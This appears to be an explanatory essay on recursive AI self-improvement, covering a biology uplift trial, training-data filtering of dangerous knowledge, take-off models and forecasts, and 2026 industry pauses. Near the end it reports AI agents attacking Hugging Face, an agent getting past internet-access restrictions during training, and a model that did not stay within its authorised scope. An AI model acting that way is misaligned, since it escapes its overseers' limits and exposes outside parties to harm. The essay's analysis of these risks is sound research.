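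The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

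This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The tasks were also simpler than a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the steps into one continuous process.

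The trial also can't separate the knowledge in the models from what novices managed to get out of them. Some failures had little to do with tacit knowledge, since the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices had no way of noticing. Newer models designed for biology make fewer such errors. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, as one would expect if people learn these skills best by watching someone else.

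A learner with a laboratory can recover some tacit knowledge through practice, which is encouraging for a system that has to learn without a teacher. Biologists usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells alive, and Hong and colleagues expected novices to find it difficult. Yet more than half of the internet group learned to do it with neither a mentor nor AI.

A machine would need good enough hands to practise with, though. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that robotics isn't close to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

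### What people keep private

Scientists are more likely to publish experiments that worked, which can badly mislead anyone who relies on journals. Erick Turner and colleagues showed this in 2008 with 74 trials of antidepressants whose results American regulators had on file. The regulators considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. An AI that read every published trial, however carefully, would have found 48 of 51 reported as positive, or 94%, when the regulators had judged only 38 of 74 positive, or 51%.

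Failed experiments can also be useful training data. In 2016 chemists at Haverford College trained a program on nearly 4,000 reactions from laboratory notebooks, including many unpublished failures. The program then chose conditions that produced crystals 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. Drug companies and chip manufacturers have decades of such records. They can let an AI use these records, but they usually insist on contracts that stop the developer from training on them, so the next model doesn't learn from them.

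Paywalls are a smaller problem because a developer can pay. Heather Piwowar and colleagues estimated in 2018 that at least 28% of journal articles were free to read, so most were behind a paywall or otherwise hard to get. But in 2024 the academic publisher Wiley sold an AI developer the right to use previously published books for $23 million, about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure every five hours.

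Classified knowledge isn't for sale. The historian Peter Galison estimated in 2004 that the United States had five to ten times as many pages of classified material as its libraries received from the open literature. Most of those pages probably contain little science, but some concern weapons and codes, which governments have researched extensively. A system working for a government might get access to this material, but one working for a company usually wouldn't.

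### The disputed enzyme discovery

It can be hard to tell whether an AI has discovered something or learned it from someone's private work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating, CRISPR-like pattern next to the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody yet knows what the system does. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments.

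Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described essentially the same thing and that his group had been studying the system for years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group had also been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre says he put drafts of his dissertation into a private Claude account.

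Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he couldn't prove it. He raises the possibility that his material somehow ended up in Claude's training data, but thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than the announcement implied. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin says four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic says it didn't train the model on user transcripts, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work.

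The two groups may have found the same pattern independently. Earlier research had already identified the enzyme, and a team at Stanford independently described a similar but distinct system, so several people were working in roughly the same area. If the two groups did find the pattern independently, keeping it private protected it very little, because an AI could find it again in the DNA sequences. A chip manufacturer's secrets are much safer, because outsiders don't have the factory data those secrets came from.

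Finkelstein expects that many scientists will hesitate to give these tools unpublished results, even if Anthropic did nothing wrong. AI systems could therefore have less access to private science.

### Why AI research is different

An AI working inside a leading AI company has unusually good access to knowledge about AI. The company owns its code, the results of its successful and failed training runs, and the messages in which staff discuss what went wrong. The company can train on these records without anyone else's permission. A drug company's records could be just as detailed, but an AI developer would have to persuade that company to share them.

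AI research also leaves a much more complete record than most work. An agent's logs contain the changes it makes to a training program and often its reasons for them, whereas a biologist may adjust how she handles a pipette without mentioning it. As agents do more of the research, more of the field's know-how becomes text that later models can learn from. Anthropic has already used records of its researchers' sessions with Claude to test how well models choose the next step.

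This access doesn't extend to rival companies' methods. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly because other developers might learn from it how to speed up their work. Some knowledge also remains only in people's heads. A log may show that a researcher dropped an idea but not what made her suspicious of it, and current models are worst at this kind of judgement. The company's records also contain little about how to make the chips it uses.

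Developers can also produce private knowledge in other fields. Anthropic set up its own biology laboratory in spring 2026, where one team both trains Claude in biology and runs experiments. That should help, but one new laboratory can't quickly match the records the drug industry has built up over decades.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers can deliberately keep a model ignorant of something by removing documents about it before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge that might help someone make biological weapons. Their full filter had two stages:

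1. A program looked for words from a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to raise concern and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and removed those that seemed to be about the dangerous subject.

This filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version, which removed every document that failed the first stage.

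They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. When the filtered models evaluated each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance on the dangerous subject. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop. The models still lacked most of this dangerous knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens about the subject. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as durable as safeguards added after training.

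O'Brien and colleagues caution that their questions tested facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge, not the ability to do anything dangerous, and that they didn't try to make their models competitive with the best of a similar size. The filtered models also did well when given a passage that contained the answer, so filtering didn't stop them from using information they were given.

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models spanning two orders of magnitude in size. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which damaged other abilities less. For their largest models, the effect on medical text was like cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000.

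No company is known to filter a field as large as AI research out of its training data. Several leading developers say they filter out harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained exactly what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the removal of duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

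### Whether leaving out AI research would slow self-improvement

If removing AI research had the same effect as removing medicine, a factor of 7,000, the loss would equal about eight years of progress in algorithmic efficiency, which roughly triples every year. But that factor is based on how well a model predicts medical text, which is an uncertain guide to how well it would do research.

Filtering out AI research would probably reduce a model's general ability more than filtering out a narrow part of biology. AI research relies heavily on mathematics, statistics and programming, which customers also want models to be good at. A filter broad enough to remove all of that would ruin the model for most technical work. Removing only papers about neural networks would do much less harm, but the model would keep most of the skills it needs to work out what was in them. Filtering by keyword would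 also catch unrelated text, because words such as "model" and "training" appear in articles about fashion and football. And a model that knew nothing about AI research couldn't do the kind of safety work that Anthropic's agents did on supervising stronger models.

Filtering would also achieve little if the system could look things up. O'Brien and colleagues' models could use facts missing from their training data once they were given a relevant passage, and a more capable system could presumably do the same with a machine learning textbook. To prevent this, the developer would have to control what the system read while working, including the company's own code. A company that wants AI to do its research would have little reason to impose such controls. They are more plausible for models the public uses, but there they would not slow the loop inside the company.

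Suppose a developer did all this anyway. A capable system might still rediscover much of the missing knowledge, because experiments in AI are cheap by the standards of most sciences. The compute used for leading training runs has grown at least fourfold a year, so a run as large as the largest of 2017 would now need only about

1 ÷ 4^9 ≈ 1/260,000

of the compute of a leading run. The transformer dates from that year, and its advantage over earlier designs shows up even in small tests. A system that thought of the idea could therefore confirm it very cheaply. Thinking of it might take much longer, especially for a system that had never read an account of how AI researchers work.

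Recent discoveries would be harder to recover. Repeating a leading training run from 2024 would still take about a sixteenth of the compute of a leading run today, and some improvements show their full value only at large scale. But developers publish little about their latest methods, so filtering public text would remove few of them.

AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, rediscovered standard sequences of moves that Go players had developed over centuries, then came to play some of its own instead. People have also rediscovered secrets. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method in 1977, twenty years before the British government made Cocks's work public. Such cases probably make rediscovery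 look easier than it is, because nobody hears about the secrets that outsiders never found.

Filtering training data should work better for medicine than for AI research. A system that had never read the results of clinical trials couldn't work them out by reasoning alone, and repeating the trials would take years. Experiments in AI research are faster, which makes it a good field for self-improvement but also makes its knowledge hard to withhold, because a system could rediscover the results by running the experiments itself.

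Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A similar test for AI research could train a system only on text from before 2017, give it a fixed supply of chips, and measure how long it takes to find something as good as the transformer. The hard part would be making sure no later text got into the training data.

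## How fast the change could be and where it would stop

A system with access to all the knowledge it needed could take months or decades to become superintelligent, or it could stall long before it got there. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to introduce these possibilities. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages. Each pull raised the number of neutrons to a new level, where it stayed. After the last pull, the number doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

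By then each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, a number physicists call *k*. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and without them *k* would have been 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did. The speed of growth depended as much on the delay between generations as on *k*, and the same is true of AI.

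Yudkowsky uses *k* as a loose label for the return on reinvested thinking, without claiming that AI resembles uranium. He distinguishes an intelligence "fizzle" (*k* below 1), a "combustion" (*k* slightly above 1) and an "explosion" (*k* far above 1, with short delays).

### A stall

The argument that self-improvement would fizzle out is that many problems need exponentially more computation for each step of improvement. Suppose an AI that does *w* units of work on itself gains log(*w*) units of ability. A million units of work would gain it 13.8 units of ability. If it adds those 13.8 units to its work and tries again, it gains log(1,000,013.8), only about 0.00001 more than the first time.

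Yudkowsky argues against returns this poor by pointing to human evolution, which didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is extremely oversimplified. The estimates of r are better evidence against such a severe stall because most are near or above 1, though they come from years when computing power was growing quickly. A milder stall requires only an r below 1 and a fixed supply of people and chips, and could come after years of useful progress.

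### A burst that ends at a bottleneck

Cunningham and colleagues give a simple equation for the temporary growth spurt that follows when AI can improve only some parts of model training. For two processes that training needs, it is

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Each fraction is the compute that a process uses, so the equation just adds up the bill. Suppose AI can improve only the second process, which starts out using 90% of the compute:

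| Improvement in the second process | Total compute needed | Overall improvement | Second process's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 | None | 90% |
| 10-fold | 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 | 5.3-fold | 47% |
| 100-fold | 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 | 9.2-fold | 8% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 | 9.9-fold | 0.9% |

The last column also shows how much the loop has weakened. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.9%. After a 1,000-fold improvement, another 1% adds less than 0.01%, so the resulting models are hardly any better at finding the next improvement. Overall efficiency cannot rise more than tenfold unless somebody improves the first process.

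From outside, the early part of such a burst would look like the start of an explosion. Another burst could begin if AI later learned to improve the first process, which by then would be using almost all the compute.

### Steady exponential progress

In the growth equation with a fixed stock of chips, growth stays exponential only if r is exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But chips are not fixed. If AI does all the research and the number of chips running it grows at a constant rate, software settles into a constant rate too:

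growth rate of software = r ÷ (1 − r) × growth rate of chips

The formula assumes that research effort equals software quality times the number of chips, and it holds only for r below 1. When r is 0.5, software improves as fast as the supply of chips grows, which is about 3.3-fold a year at the recent pace. When r is 0.8, software's continuous growth rate is four times that of the chip supply, or roughly 120-fold a year. So progress could be extremely fast even if the loop couldn't sustain an acceleration by itself. The formula ignores any shortage of experiments, which would lower these figures, perhaps by a lot.

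A minimum generation time could also make growth exponential, as in the earlier example of loops that never take less than a month.

### An explosion that levels off

Nobody expects even an explosion to continue forever. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates how growth might end with the logistic equation, which biologists use for populations that run out of space. If M is the highest level that A can reach, the growth rate is

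k × (1 − A/M)

where k is now the growth rate far below the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as at the beginning. At half the ceiling it is half as fast. A system whose abilities doubled every month would therefore show almost no sign of slowing until the last few months.

In Toby Ord's account, progress becomes fast but steady once the loops can't get much shorter, and later levels off. He warns against assuming that the final system would be perfectly rational or all-knowing, because growth could stop at the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available data, well below what intelligence could in principle achieve.

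### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden change

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, have long disagreed about how much warning the world would get. Christiano expects a gradual take-off, which he defined in 2018 as one where world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output has recently grown about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes 19% growth a year, so even a gradual take-off would be far faster than any growth the world economy has had.

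His argument is fairly short:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse one would have almost as large an effect on the world.
3. So growth will already be very fast when the most capable systems arrive.

Chimpanzees are the obvious counterexample, because they are closely related to us but have far less than a tenth of our technology. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas AI developers are trying to make every version useful.

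In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky accepts the first step and rejects the second. He points out that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the critical one but produced hardly any power. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and reached a tenth of its value. He also returns to his argument from the debate with Hanson that small changes in brain design had enormous effects. Evolution found those changes without looking for them, so AI developers could come across something similar.

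He also thinks economic output is a poor warning signal. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay is testing and bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely affect growth. He expects output to stay on trend until some system is capable enough to bypass human institutions altogether.

The record since 2021 fits Christiano's view better on capabilities. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen fairly smoothly with training compute, and imperfect models have been useful enough for AI companies' revenue to triple every year. Yudkowsky's view fits better on the economy, since nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and others saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment. Smooth progress so far doesn't rule out a threshold ahead, and Christiano doesn't claim it does. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI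 Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

Gradual change can also be too fast to react to. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly lower than the one before. In the earlier forecast it discusses, Tom Davidson expected AI to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

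### How large a software explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 study for Forethought put probabilities on the size of an explosion driven by software alone. Their simulation of fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips depends mainly on three inputs:

| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
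| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Total improvement possible before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 tenfold steps | 11 tenfold steps |

The returns to research shrink as software gets closer to its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means the recent annual gain from better software and more chips combined, roughly a tenfold increase in effective training compute.

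The result depends heavily on the first input. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If it improved eight times as fast for a year, it would rise by a factor of 3^8, or about 6,600, which is nearly four tenfold steps. A jump of the middle size would therefore produce more than three years of progress in one year, even if r were exactly 1 and nothing accelerated afterwards. Ten years of progress in one year is much harder to reach because it requires both a high r and a distant ceiling.

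An eightfold jump is hard to check in advance. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but people still supervised all the work. Full automation would add far more researchers, but they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. If researchers and compute can't easily replace each other, the jump might be closer to twofold than eightfold, and most of the 60% would disappear.

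### How much room is left

The third input is the least certain. To estimate it, Forethought asked people for ways software could become more efficient than the human brain and for guesses at how large the gains would be, then had others review the answers. One of the study's two researchers later agreed in an online comment that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also make it more likely that progress stopped early.

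The human brain gives a rough lower bound on how efficient AI software could become. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching the brain would probably take around 10^15 operations a second, with a wide margin of error. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person who becomes an expert in that time uses something like 10^24 operations. If the first AI to match expert researchers needed a training run of 10^28 operations, software that learned as efficiently as the brain could do the same with a ten-thousandth of the compute. That is four tenfold improvements, and even the low end of Forethought's range is six. The comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain, so it may underestimate the compute that human learning requires.

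Physics leaves a lot of room for better hardware. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ordinary silicon chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. The physical minimum for energy use is much lower. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, a limit Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, over 200 million times as much. Each operation erases many bits, so the gap is smaller than that but still large. Energy supply is also a distant limit, because the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 50,000 times as much power as the world's electricity supply.

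These are limits on computing, and more computing wouldn't remove the need for experiments or make chaotic systems predictable. Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner could lose a game from a bad enough starting position. A software explosion could therefore end with a system that was superhuman at mathematics and programming but had no results yet from its first clinical trial.

Some measures of ability can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. As a system's reliability approaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes rises without limit. METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model never failed at the kinds of task in the test, but it would be little evidence of how well the model handles harder tasks or how efficiently it learns.

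### Forecasts with dates

Most published forecasts are about milestones on the way to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, divides the path into five stages:

1. An automated coder can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.
2. A superhuman AI researcher can automate the rest of AI research as well.
3. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better at it than the best people.
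4. An AI that outperforms top experts can do so at virtually every cognitive task.
5. A superintelligence is ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the typical professional.

The time between the first stage and the last is a forecast of take-off speed, separate from the date at which take-off starts.

Clark's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) is the best-known recent forecast of automated research. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. Metaculus collects predictions from the public, and OpenAI has set itself a target.

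| Who | When | What | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", which passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The first general AI system, which must also be able to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
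| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

The figures in the last two rows are conditional on reaching the milestone before 2100. The panel's median chance of that happening was 80%, so the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

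Clark bases his forecast on public evidence, mainly rapid gains on tests of research skills. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a test of improving small language models through further training, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by human researchers. He also cites a rise from about 2% to 93.9% on a widely used test of fixing real software, but that is weaker evidence. OpenAI had already dismissed a version of the test in February, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training.

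Clark admits that AI can't yet come up with radical new ideas but, like Anthropic, thinks that most progress doesn't need them. The two rejected NeurIPS projects count against this view, because good engineering wasn't enough in those cases. Clark's forecast is also about what a system could do. He expects the first demonstration to involve a small model, because leading models are much more expensive and depend on many skilled people.

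### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. A system could automate AI research and still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test because it was a mediocre judge or hospital administrator. But definitions can't easily explain all 22 years. Anyone who accepts both dates is predicting that the self-improvement loop will stall or that its gains will stay narrow, because AI that could build its own successors in 2028 would otherwise match good professionals well before 2050.

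Forecasters also extrapolate different trends. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four to four and a half months, as the AI Futures Project estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, models would reach a month of work in mid-2027. At the average pace from 2019 to 2025, about seven months per doubling, they would reach it in spring 2028. They would reach a year of work in autumn 2028 at the faster pace and in mid-2030 at the slower one. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so neither extrapolation has much data to support it for tasks that take a month or a year.

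Forecasts also seem to depend on where people work. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. There is good reason to take the company researchers seriously, because they see unreleased models and internal results. But they may have chosen their employer because they already expected fast progress, and Clark co-founded one of the companies. The interviewees largely agreed about the route from coding assistants to autonomous researchers. Their predictions diverged only after that point, where there is nothing to extrapolate from.

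Outsiders may find it increasingly hard to tell which forecast is right. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models in-house if they could do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping them in-house was that releasing them would help competitors.

The slower forecasts may also be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't show that 2028 is right, because the experts could underestimate benchmark progress and still be right about how long it takes to turn high scores into reliable work.

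### Slowing down on purpose

All these forecasts assume developers continue their work, but in 2026 several of them paused parts of it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

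In September an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, the Associated Press and Press Trust of India reported. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

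These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work at short notice, even with competitors close behind, but not that it would stop for long. All of them followed accidents or failed tests, and each company decided for itself when to resume. By November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI can't have stopped development for more than a few weeks. In February Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

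Ord suggests rules that wouldn't depend on an accident, such as a limit on how much capabilities may rise each month, or compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels. Either would need a trusted measure of capability and a way to inspect unreleased models.

Inspections would also have to become much faster. METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic in 2026. If AI were progressing ten times as fast, the models could gain two years' worth of today's progress during an assessment that long, unless the company paused development.
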